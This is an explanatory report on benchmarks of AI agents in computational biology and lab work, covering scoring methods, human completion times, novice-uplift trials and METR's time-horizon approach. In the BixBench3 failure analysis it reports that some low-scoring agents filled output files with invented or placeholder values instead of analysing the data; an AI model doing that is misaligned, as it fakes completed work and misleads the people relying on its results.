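Several teams have built benchmarks for computational biology since 2025, but almost none report human completion times. BixBench and CompBioBench consist of short, separate analyses. In GeneBench-Pro, agents estimate quantities from messy simulated data. SpatialBench-Long and scBench-Long require agents to draw a conclusion from real data on tissues and single cells. BIABench covers microscope images, and in BixBench3 an agent redoes the data analysis of a whole published study. Most of the run times below come from *BixBench3* by Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026). Its survey of earlier benchmarks gives no run time for BixBench or GeneBench-Pro and no score for CompBioBench.

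| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score | Agent run time per task | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BixBench | nearly 300 questions | 75% (GPT-Rosalind) | – | not given |
| CompBioBench | 100 | – | 11 to 18 min on average | not given |
| GeneBench-Pro | 129 | 37.8% (GPT-6 Astra) | – | estimated at 10 to 40 h |
| SpatialBench-Long | 24 | 11.1% (GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 2 to 45 min | not given |
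| scBench-Long | 21 | 25.4% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 4 to 65 min | not given |
| BIABench | 16 | no overall pass rate | limit of 4 h | not given |
| BixBench3 | 20 | 0.48 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 6.8 h on average | not given |

The scores are in different units. The 75% on BixBench is a share of questions, the 11.1% on SpatialBench-Long is a share of runs that reached the right conclusion, and the 0.48 on BixBench3 means the agent reproduced about half of the data files it had to make. BixBench no longer separates models well. In results OpenAI published in April 2026, GPT-Rosalind scored 75% and GPT-5, from the previous August, scored 73%.

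Koch and colleagues call BixBench3 the biology benchmark with the longest horizon so far, but they measure run time and tokens, while METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people. Their survey puts the two kinds of measurement side by side, listing 16 hours or more of human time for METR's longest tasks and three minutes of GPT-5.6 Sol's run time per task for SWE-bench Verified.

### GeneBench-Pro

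In *GeneBench-Pro*, Li and Ho (2026) of OpenAI present 129 problems, mostly in genetics. For each problem, the agent gets data files, a short description of the experiment and a definition of what it should estimate. It must choose the method itself. The data contain faults like those in real data, such as outliers, data entry errors and differences between batches of samples.

One problem is about screening for an inherited disease that a child can have only if both parents carry a faulty copy of a gene. The agent has to estimate the probability that a person of African ancestry who tests negative is still a carrier, and the probability that this person would have an affected child with a partner from a given list.

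The agent first has to work out who carries a faulty copy. Some faulty copies are missing a stretch of DNA, but other features of the genome can produce similar measurements, so an agent that doesn't rule them out finds too many carriers. Next, it has to estimate how often the test misses a carrier, using control samples of known status. The test detects the missing stretch less well in people of African ancestry, so a single average for everyone would be wrong. Finally, the agent needs the share of carriers among all the partners, but only some of them took the test, and they are not typical of the whole list.

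An invented example shows how an early mistake affects later answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are carriers, and the test misses 30 of them and never flags a non-carrier. Then 930 people test negative, and 3.2% of them are carriers. An agent that assumed the test misses only 10 carriers would get 1.1% instead. The child's risk is the person's chance of being a carrier, multiplied by the partner's chance and by one quarter, so it would also be about a third of the correct value, even if the agent made no other mistakes. In the actual problem, the correct answers are 3.96% for the person and 0.277%, or about one in 360, for the child, and the agent must get every requested number right to pass.

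Li and Ho call a step a *decision point* if a plausible wrong choice there leads to a substantially different answer. The problems have 3 to 13 decision points, with a median of six. If an agent made each decision correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve 51% of problems with three decision points, 26% of those with six and 5% of those with 13. Li and Ho do not report whether success falls this way. Success rates by number of decision points would be the closest thing in this benchmark to a curve of success against task length.

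Li and Ho simulated the data so that each problem would have only one defensible answer. With real data, good analysts would differ from the answer key more often as the chain of decisions got longer, and the benchmark would look difficult for the wrong reason. Li and Ho also checked that reasonable alternative choices still lead to acceptable answers and that mistakes lead to clearly different ones.

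Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems and found errors. One reviewer noticed that the answer key for a problem about a standard genetic method used a different method. Another found that a faulty formula had produced unrealistic family data. Li and Ho corrected these errors, but the other 47 problems have had no outside review. Li and Ho also acknowledge that simulated data are smaller in scale and more completely documented than data from real studies.

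Scores on GeneBench-Pro have risen quickly. GPT-5.2 passed 4.9% of the time, GPT-5.5 12.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 28.7%, or 31.5% in its Pro mode. The best model from a company other than OpenAI was Claude Opus 4.8, with 16.0%. The AI software company Vellum reports 37.8% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) predicted in June that models might saturate the benchmark by the end of the year, but GPT-6 Astra was still far from doing so. GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

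Li and Ho ran GPT-5.6 Sol ten times on each problem. It failed all ten runs on 46% of the problems and solved 30% of them at least half the time. So, as on METR's tasks, the overall success rate is a poor guide to how the model will do on any one problem. The pass rate also depended heavily on how much the model reasoned before answering, and was only 3.7% at the lowest reasoning setting.

The weaker models often noticed a fault in the data and then failed to change their analysis enough. In one problem, the agent had to estimate how a genetic variant affects the amount of a protein, using measurements of six fragments of that protein. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both discarded four bad calibration runs. GPT-5.5 then averaged all six fragments, although two of them responded to the variant differently from the others. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly left those two out. The evidence comes from a few pairs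 of runs that Li and Ho selected, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

OpenAI wrote the benchmark and sells the models that do best on it. It used GPT models to make the problems harder, which should have disadvantaged those models, if anything. It has also given 50 unpublished problems to Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently.

The human times are much less well supported than the scores. Li and Ho write that a typical problem would take an unaided expert 10 to 40 hours, as "a rough point of reference", and do not explain where the figure comes from. OpenAI's announcement, published the same day, gives 20 to 40 hours and attributes this to a survey of the reviewers. The 11 reviewers could see the full solution to each problem, and neither document mentions anyone being timed while solving one. People who already know which two fragments to leave out may find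 it hard to judge how long they would have taken to work that out.

Both ranges also describe a typical problem, while calculating a time horizon requires the time a human would take on each problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's 28.7% pass rate on problems of roughly 20 or 30 hours provides only one imprecise point, which many different success curves could fit.

### BixBench3

BixBench3, which the company Edison Scientific released in August 2026, is based on 20 published studies that together used 17 kinds of measurement. Koch and colleagues designed it to resemble cases where a scientist chooses a study's question and main methods, then hands over the data analysis.

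The agent receives the study's raw data, which average 67 GB and range from 7 to 241 GB. It also gets the research objective, instructions on method, and a list of the files it must produce and their exact formats. The instructions name the programs, settings, comparisons and cutoffs the original researchers used, but don't include their results. The agent works on a computer with 32 virtual processors and has up to 24 hours. It can install software and download general reference data, such as genomes. A language model reviews its other web requests and blocks anything that could reveal the answers, including the original paper.

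Each agent has to produce 138 artifacts across the 20 tasks, between 4 and 14 per task. A program compares each artifact with the corresponding file from the published study.

### One task from raw data to grade

One of the tasks comes from a study of the roundworm *C. elegans*. The researchers wanted to know how losing a gene called TCER-1 affects the activity of other genes and the worm's small RNAs, short molecules that can silence genes. They sequenced both in normal worms and in two mutant strains, with three samples of each. The agent starts from the sequencing files and works through four stages:

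1. **Counting.** It removes poor-quality sequences, matches the rest to the worm genome and counts them. After adjusting for how much data each sample has, it saves one table for genes and one for small RNAs.

2. **Comparing.** It calculates how much each gene and each small RNA differs between mutant and normal worms, and whether chance could explain the difference. This gives two more tables.

3. **Selecting.** It lists the genes and small RNAs that at least doubled in both mutant strains, and those that at least halved. This gives four lists.

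4. **Combining.** It pairs small RNAs with the genes they target. For each strain, it saves a full table, a list of genes that became more active as their small RNAs declined, and a list of genes that did the reverse. This gives six files.

That makes 14 artifacts, the most of any task. The instructions leave few choices open. For the gene counts, for example, they specify the exact command for removing poor-quality sequences and the version of the matching program.

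The program grades a table of counts on its rows, columns and values. Suppose the published table has 20,000 genes and the agent's table has 18,000 of them and no others. The score for rows is an F1 score, which is twice the number of shared rows divided by the total number of rows in the two tables. Here it is 36,000/38,000, or 0.95. If all nine sample columns match, the F1 score for columns is 1.

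For the values, Koch and colleagues use Lin's concordance correlation coefficient:

2s<sub>xy</sub> / (s<sub>x</sub>² + s<sub>y</sub>² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here x stands for the published values and y for the agent's, s<sub>xy</sub> is their covariance, s<sub>x</sub>² and s<sub>y</sub>² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this coefficient drops when the scale is wrong. If each of the agent's counts were double the published one, the ordinary correlation would be 1, but the concordance would be below 0.8. For some data, the program takes logarithms of the values first.

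Suppose the concordance is 0.90. The program multiplies the three numbers and gets 0.95 × 1 × 0.90 = 0.85, which is above the 0.80 threshold, so the table passes. If the agent had misnamed one of the nine sample columns, the column F1 score would have been 0.89 and the product 0.76, and the table would have failed. The task score is the share of artifacts that pass, so an agent that gets seven of the 14 right scores 0.5.

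Claude Opus 5 came seventh, with 0.41. It lost several places because it misnamed columns and so did not follow the required file formats on three tasks, including the worm study. When Koch and colleagues left those tasks out for every model, it scored 0.455, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.458. A person could probably have corrected the column names in minutes, but the agent had been given the exact names, and a program that expected them would have failed to read the file.

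### How strict the pass threshold is

To set the threshold, Koch and colleagues asked experts to rate 25 artifacts from 1 to 5 by how well they preserved the biological meaning of the published version. A rating of 4 meant that an artifact had real differences, but none that changed the main interpretation. The threshold was set at 0.80, the average artifact score of those rated 4 or 5.

Because the threshold is the average score of the acceptable artifacts, some of them would fail it unless they all scored exactly 0.80. The threshold therefore probably rejects a fair amount of work that an expert would accept, and agents may be somewhat better than their scores suggest. The experts' ratings and the program's scores agreed quite well overall, with a rank correlation of 0.76, but all 25 artifacts came from one model, GLM 5.2.

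GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, 0.48, followed by Kimi K3 with 0.47, then GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 0.46 each. The lowest of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, scored 0.00. Each model attempted each task only once, so the order of the top four means very little.

The score is also an average of partial results. An agent could score 0.48 by completing about half of the studies and failing the rest, or by getting about half of the files right in every study. A scientist would find the first agent much more useful. To calculate a time horizon, researchers would have to decide how much of a study an agent must reproduce to succeed.

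### Where the agents failed

Agents did much worse on the largest datasets. The average score across all models was 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data, 0.34 on those with 50 to 100 GB and 0.10 on those with more than 100 GB. Large files take longer to process, which leaves the agent less time for a second attempt within 24 hours. But there were only 20 tasks, and the studies with the most data could easily be harder for other reasons. Scores also varied by field, with neuroscience and cell biology among the lowest.

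The evidence on the length of the analysis is more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract compares an average of 0.36 for artifacts one or two steps from the raw data with 0.24 for those three or more steps away. Splitting up the first group gives a less tidy picture:

| Steps from raw data | Artifacts | Average share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 44 | 0.44 |
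| 3 or more | 38 | 0.24 |

Koch's summary, also titled *BixBench3* (2026), states that performance generally declined along the chain, citing the 0.30 and the 0.24 but not the 0.44. If errors only built up from one step to the next, artifacts two steps away should score lower than those they depend on. One possible explanation is that some artifacts have to match more exactly than others. A table of counts must agree with the published one across thousands of genes, but later results may still match despite small differences in the counts. The artifacts at each distance also come from different mixes of studies.

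For six of the 13 models, the drop at three or more steps was statistically significant, so longer chains seem to be harder. But the number of steps is a poor measure of how long a task would take a person. In the worm study, for example, a person might spend a day getting the first table right and ten minutes making a list from it.

Koch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review each run and tag it with up to ten kinds of failure. Runs in the lowest-scoring quarter were twice as likely as the average run to stop before finishing, and 2.2 times as likely to get stuck retrying a failing command. Of the 65 runs in the top quarter, only one stopped early and none got stuck. Some low-scoring agents also filled files with invented or placeholder values instead of analysing the data. The worst runs were less likely to use the right method with the wrong settings, presumably because an agent has to get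 some way into an analysis before it can make that mistake.

GPT-5.5 could see the grades when it assigned the tags, which weakens this evidence. A reviewer who knows that a run scored zero will look harder for a reason. The link between stopping early and a low score is still plausible, because a missing file scores zero.

### More time and money did not mean better results

An average attempt at a BixBench3 task took 6.8 hours, 102 million tokens and $43. The longest attempt took the full 24 hours, and the most expensive cost $525. Models' average cost per task ranged from $0.35 to $129, with the best models in between. Kimi K3 scored 0.01 less than GPT-5.6 Sol but cost 55% less. Average token use per task ranged from 28 to 179 million among models that scored at least 0.40, and from 8 to 285 million among the rest.

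This compares different models, so it does not show whether a given model would do better with a larger token budget. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate on GeneBench-Pro rose from 3.7% to 28.7% when it reasoned for longer, and AISI found a similar effect in cybersecurity. A strong model can benefit from extra tokens even if weaker models use more tokens without making progress.

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 16 tasks from published studies that used microscope images. An agent might have to count cells, outline them, or follow bacteria through a film of 800 frames. The images are often too large for a model to view directly, so the agent has to inspect them with code or specialised software. Pan and colleagues gave most agents up to four hours per task and ran each one three times.

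Each run received two scores. The outcome score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the agent's results match the study's own. For outlines, it measures how much the two areas overlap. For the process score, a model that can read images uses an expert's rubric to judge the choice of method, the quality checks and the documentation.

Scores varied more between repeated runs of the same agent than between different agents. Neither the process score nor the time spent showed which runs were correct. Someone with three sets of cell counts from the same agent and no answer key could not choose between them by knowing that one took three hours and another 20 minutes, because an agent can spend hours on an unsuitable method or find the right one quickly.

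Agents did well on routine two-dimensional images, but on some tasks with a third dimension or a time axis, no agent scored above 0.19. Pan and colleagues wrote two versions of each task, one with a biologist's brief request and one with an expert's suggested procedure. The added detail made little difference to this gap, so not knowing which method to use was probably not the main problem on these tasks.

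### When the agent has to choose the method

Because BixBench3 specifies the method, it can't show whether an agent would have chosen a good one or asked a question worth answering. Koch and colleagues specified the method because an agent that used a different but equally valid one would otherwise produce different numbers and fail. The agent also has to reproduce the published files, including any mistakes in them.

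Comparing BixBench3 with GeneBench-Pro suggests that models differ much more when they have to choose their own methods, as they do on GeneBench-Pro. GLM 5.2 scored 0.46 on BixBench3, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.48, but on GeneBench-Pro GLM 5.2 passed 4.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 28.7%. One explanation is that the two models are about equally good at carrying out a plan, but GPT-5.6 Sol is much better at making one. The benchmarks differ in other ways too. GeneBench-Pro gives no credit for partial success, which magnifies differences between models, and OpenAI ran the GeneBench-Pro tests itself.

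On scBench-Long, agents also choose their own methods. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* reports that the best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, reached the right conclusion in 16 of 63 runs. Agents often drew the wrong conclusion from correct intermediate results. In tasks on melanoma, a skin cancer, they had to identify which immune cells were reacting to the tumour. The data showed which cells were physically attached to tumour cells and which had multiplied, but agents often relied on well-known marker genes instead.

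This differs somewhat from how Diks and colleagues interpret SpatialBench-Long, where the best systems succeeded in 8 of 72 runs. They think small errors in individual steps add up until the conclusion is wrong, and that agents must first become competent at those steps. Each interpretation could be right for different tasks. On scBench-Long, unsuccessful runs still averaged 59% on rubrics for their intermediate steps, compared with 76% for successful runs.

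GPT-5.5 succeeded in 10 of 63 scBench-Long runs with each of two scaffolds, but on different tasks. So systems with the same success rate can have different abilities, even when they use the same model.

### The shortage of timed experts

None of these results can give a time horizon without human completion times. The 6.8 hours that agents spent on BixBench3 is not a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in biology, and solving some GeneBench-Pro problems does not show that the model has a horizon of 10 to 40 hours.

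Cost is an obvious reason for the shortage. If a GeneBench-Pro problem takes 20 hours, having experts attempt all 129 once would take 2,580 hours, slightly more than METR spent on all 800-odd baselines for its original paper. This would cost about $516,000 at the $200 an hour that OpenAI assumes, and several times that if each problem were attempted several times. The experts would also have to come from many specialties, since someone who studies tumour genetics may know little about forensic DNA.

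Some software benchmarks with very long tasks rely on estimates of how long a person would take. According to Koch and colleagues, the estimates for the 20 projects in SWE-Marathon range from 40 to 400 hours. BixBench3 has no such estimates. Koch says most earlier scientific benchmarks consist mainly of analyses that would take a person about an hour, which suggests that BixBench3's tasks are longer, but not how much longer.

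The time the original researchers spent would not be a good substitute, because they had to decide what to analyse and probably tried things that did not work, while the agent receives a finished plan. Someone who followed the same plan would presumably need much less time. Whether to count waiting also matters, because part of an agent's 6.8 hours is spent waiting for programs that would run just as long for a person.

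Timing experts on BixBench3 would also show how often people succeed. Published descriptions of methods often leave out details, and Koch and colleagues acknowledge that some of theirs may be incomplete. A skilled bioinformatician who followed the instructions might reproduce 95% of the artifacts or only 60%. An agent's score of 0.48 would be poor in the first case and quite close to human performance in the second.

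## Results in laboratory work

A language model can plan an experiment and interpret the results, but it cannot do the physical part. Researchers have therefore measured AI's usefulness in the wet lab indirectly. Some compare its answers on written tests about laboratory work with experts' answers. Others compare people who do tasks with an AI's advice with people who do them without it. Neither method gives a time horizon, partly because the length of a laboratory task depends so much on what researchers count toward it.

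### Hands-on time and elapsed time

*Elapsed time* includes waiting for cells to grow or supplies to arrive, and *hands-on time* does not.

Suppose a technician grows a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria overnight, a very routine task. In the evening, she spends ten minutes adding a few bacteria from a frozen stock to a flask of nutrient broth. The flask sits in a warm shaker for 16 hours. In the morning, she spends 15 minutes checking that the bacteria have grown and putting them away.

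| What counts as the task | Length |
|---|---|
| Writing the instructions | 5 minutes |
| Hands-on time | 25 minutes |
| Elapsed time | 16 hours 25 minutes |
| Elapsed time, including a three-day wait for broth | 3 days 16 hours 25 minutes |

The elapsed time without the delivery is 39 times the hands-on time, or more than five doublings. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as in METR's November results, AI would need about 19 months to go from a time horizon equal to the hands-on time to one equal to the elapsed time. Growing ten flasks at once would also reduce the hands-on time per flask but barely change the elapsed time.

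Experiments often fail too. If one culture in four fails because of contamination or a dead stock, the technician needs 1.33 attempts on average. That adds only eight minutes to her hands-on time, but each failure delays her by about another day. A beginner following the same instructions would probably fail more often. The human time therefore depends on luck and manual skill as well as knowledge, and a single timed attempt is a poor estimate of it.

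Only the first row of the table describes work that a language model could do alone. Most written tests of AI's laboratory skills cover this kind of work.

### Written tests

LAB-Bench, from 2024, was one of the first benchmarks for practical biology research. Its multiple-choice questions cover skills such as finding information in papers, working with DNA sequences and spotting mistakes in *protocols*, the step-by-step instructions for experiments. Models have since come close to saturating parts of it. They have scored above the human baseline on questions about joining pieces of DNA, though Laurent, Bou and colleagues caution in *LABBench2* (2026) that this baseline has limitations.

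LABBench2 is a harder successor with more than 1,900 tasks, which require the AI to produce an answer instead of choosing one from a list. Models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original. In the protocol questions, an expert introduces an error into a protocol, such as a wrong incubation temperature, and describes the bad result it would cause. The AI must find the error and is instructed to name only one, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. If an AI suggested five changes and each required a new overnight culture, a technician could need most of a week to try them in turn.

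In other tasks, the AI must design a complete DNA-joining experiment, which a program checks by simulation. Models did very poorly when they had to look up the DNA sequences themselves. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that LABBench2 leaves out physical lab work, ambiguous goals and projects that take days or weeks.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares models with experts more directly. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the institute's open-ended biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. In biology, the best models scored about 60% higher than the experts, which works out at roughly 61%. On biology troubleshooting questions, which ask why an experiment might have gone wrong, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or roughly 83%.

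AISI also tested troubleshooting from photographs, such as pictures of bacterial colonies in a dish. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three sets of these questions, and models first outperformed them in mid-2025. Photographs bring the test somewhat closer to what a beginner faces in a lab, but a beginner would still have to take the right picture and ask about it.

AISI reports that a model writes a detailed protocol in seconds, while an expert needs several hours. Language models grade the protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below five means that an essential part is missing. Models began to score five or higher in late 2024. AISI also had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory, which makes the scores more credible than those on BenchBench-Protocol, where nobody carries out the protocols. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for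 those with only the internet.

A person takes several hours to write the protocol, which might take weeks to carry out. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also warns that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the support that PhD researchers give in a lab.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work. They were concerned that it might help untrained people learn skills they could misuse. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to have AI and internet access and 76 to have internet access only.

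The AI group could use the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers meant to block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before Hong and colleagues assigned the groups.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no protocols, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

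The main outcome was whether people completed a core set of three tasks. The table gives the share of each group that did.

| Task | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (preparatory) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Second core task | 18% | 16% |
| Third core task | 12% | 18% |
| Additional task | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

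Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core set, which is not a statistically significant difference. Because so few people finished, the estimate of AI's effect is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's chance of success runs from about a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times it.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against the very large benefit they had assumed, but not against a moderate one.

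Limited time probably contributed to the low completion rate. Participants had to grow cells successfully before attempting the third core task. It took 45 days for half of the internet group to succeed and 31 days for half of the AI group, so many participants had little time left. A longer trial might have produced more completions in both groups, and perhaps a clearer difference between them.

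### What the laboratory times mean

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. In the AI group, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% in the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. However, Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, and did not adjust for testing several tasks, so the evidence for this benefit is weaker than the significant result suggests.

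The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average over the trial. Among people who succeeded, the median number of attempts was three in the AI group and four in the internet group. For measuring liquids, the medians were five and eight. Novices needed several tries even at this basic skill, which shows how much repetition can lengthen a bench task.

These times are hard to compare with METR's. Thirty-one days include about 22 sessions, or 88 hours in the laboratory, and participants spent some of those hours on other tasks. Hong and colleagues treat the elapsed times as a measure of overall efficiency and do not report how many hours people spent on each task. The three hardest tasks have no median time to success, because fewer than half of either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues used survival analysis to account for the people who did not succeed, whom METR's method would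 leave out.

The standard for success also depended partly on judgement. After the trial, but before learning which results came from which group, Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold on one task to a fifth of the original. The original had proved unrealistic given how little material participants received, so they based the new one on what their own staff could achieve.

Counting only completed tasks may hide some of AI's benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no benefit. They chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it is better treated as a rough estimate than as a test of whether AI helped.

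### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit for work done entirely on a computer. Its 57 novices attempted questions and longer problems from eight benchmarks. Ten people without a science background answered the shorter questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks and mostly worked either with AI or without it, but not both.

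AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds.

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert baselines. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices without AI. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The experts also could not use AI, so the comparison shows what AI can add to a novice's knowledge, not whether the novice would outperform an expert with the same tools.

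Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25%, experts 33% and a model working alone 49%. The models could often give better answers than the ones participants submitted, but participants did not always ask for these answers or recognise them.

Zhang and colleagues timed participants but published the completion times only as plots, without averages. The time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most short questions to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants also stopped if they had made no real progress since their last half-hourly check, so a short time could mean that someone had either solved the problem or given up. The group without AI had an accuracy of about 5%, so there would be few successful attempts from which to calculate a human time using METR's method.

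The 13-hour task was an exception to the overall pattern. People without AI scored 58% and those with AI scored 53%, not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues think this was because they gave both groups the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. This was only one task, and they accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence on whether AI's benefit declines as tasks get longer.

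### Why both results can be right

The two studies used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better AI does not explain the larger benefit in the computer study. Their headline figures use different scales, but their results can be compared as odds. In the computer study, AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.2. In the laboratory study, it multiplied the odds of successfully growing cells, the task with the strongest evidence of a benefit, by about 1.8.

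One likely reason is that a written test contains a clear question, which a novice can paste into a chat window to get a useful answer without understanding much of it. In a laboratory, the novice first has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language that beginners would not use.

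Novices may also struggle to tell good advice from bad. In the computer study, people with AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. Acting on a wrong answer in a laboratory can waste materials and several days, rather than just losing a mark as it would at a computer.

Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Laboratory work also requires physical skill, and watching someone handle cells without contaminating them may be more useful than reading an accurate description. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so the models often had to give advice without a picture of the participant's work.

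LABBench2, a written test, found models unreliable at finding and handling exact DNA sequences, and the laboratory trial showed the same weakness. Participants with AI were quicker to request materials for a task that depended on such sequences, but no quicker to request the right ones, because the models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. A model can therefore have a high average score on written tests and still be weak at a skill that an entire experiment depends on.

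Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmarks may overestimate how much AI helps in a physical laboratory, and that safety assessments therefore need tests in real laboratories. They do not conclude that AI is harmless. They warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI gives novices substantial help with work that used to require training, and that more people can now obtain expert knowledge. They call AI's effect in the wet lab an urgent open question.

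AISI is more positive about laboratory work. In its internal studies, novices with access to a language model succeeded at hard wet-lab tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used AI and their success at growing cells, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. Such a link would not prove that AI caused the success, because more determined people might both ask more questions and do better experiments. AISI's report does not give success rates for its internal studies, so the published trial is stronger evidence.

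Neither trial shows how much AI helps experienced biologists. Someone who already has the manual skills and can recognise a bad suggestion might benefit much more than a novice, or might need less help. Both trials also used mid-2025 models, so they do not show how much the far stronger models of late 2026 would help.

### No time horizon for bench work

AISI's report gives a time horizon for cybersecurity but none for chemistry or biology. LABBench2 and the two trials with novices do not report one for bench tasks either, and their results would be hard to convert into one. In the laboratory trial, novices did the work with AI advice, so the 5.2% success rate is theirs, not the AI's. The times also come from beginners learning on the job, not qualified people.

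## Whether human time tracks difficulty for AI

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's formula makes the stronger assumption that every doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor. For the invented bookkeeping agent, the factor was about 1.7, whether a task went from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16. On METR's own tasks, it averages about 1.8. If the factor were 1, an AI would do equally well at tasks of every length, so it would have no time horizon.

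### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applies the method to published AI scores on nine benchmarks, in areas such as science questions, contest maths, programming, computer use, video and self-driving cars. METR ran almost no new experiments and took human times from whatever sources it could find. Thomas Kwa, one of the study's two authors, supplied several himself.

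| Benchmark | Work | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Maths problems | Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right |
| Mock AIME | Contest maths | Kwa, who had sat the contest four times, divided its 180 minutes among 15 questions |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming | Kwa's usual times when practising for job interviews: 8, 20 or 40 minutes |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert-level science questions | Average of two experts' times |
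| OSWorld | Operating a computer by its screen | Length of demonstrations |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| Tesla FSD | Driving | Distance between driver interventions, at assumed speeds |

On science questions, maths and programming, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and horizons doubled every two to six months, so METR's own tasks were not an outlier. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The doubling time ranged from about three months on Mock AIME to about 20 months for Tesla's driving system, and growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any area. Kwa later estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

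For many benchmarks, METR had only an overall score, which is not enough to estimate both a horizon and how steeply success falls as human time increases. METR assumed that success fell as steeply as on its own tasks. Because METR assumed this relationship, the comparison cannot test whether human time predicts failure on those benchmarks.

Where METR had more detailed scores, how well human time tracked difficulty depended on the benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, the odds of failure rose even faster with task length than on METR's own tasks. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways other than length. Kwa assumed that they take people five times as long as the easy ones, but if the odds of failure rose with length at the rate METR usually finds, they would have to take about 40 times as long to explain the difference in success. So human time can predict difficulty well without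 causing it.

Video length had little effect on success rates on Video-MME. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR left Video-MME out of its main analysis under its rule that a time horizon is meaningless if doubling task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for most models.

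A video's length is a poor stand-in for human time, since people can skip the parts they don't need. METR therefore ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks which parts of each video matter for the answer. The model's success rate fell by less than one percentage point for each doubling of the relevant footage, and the data were compatible with no decline. METR attributes this to questions about long videos usually taking no more steps to answer than questions about short ones. Nobody timed people on either benchmark, so real human times might still predict success better.

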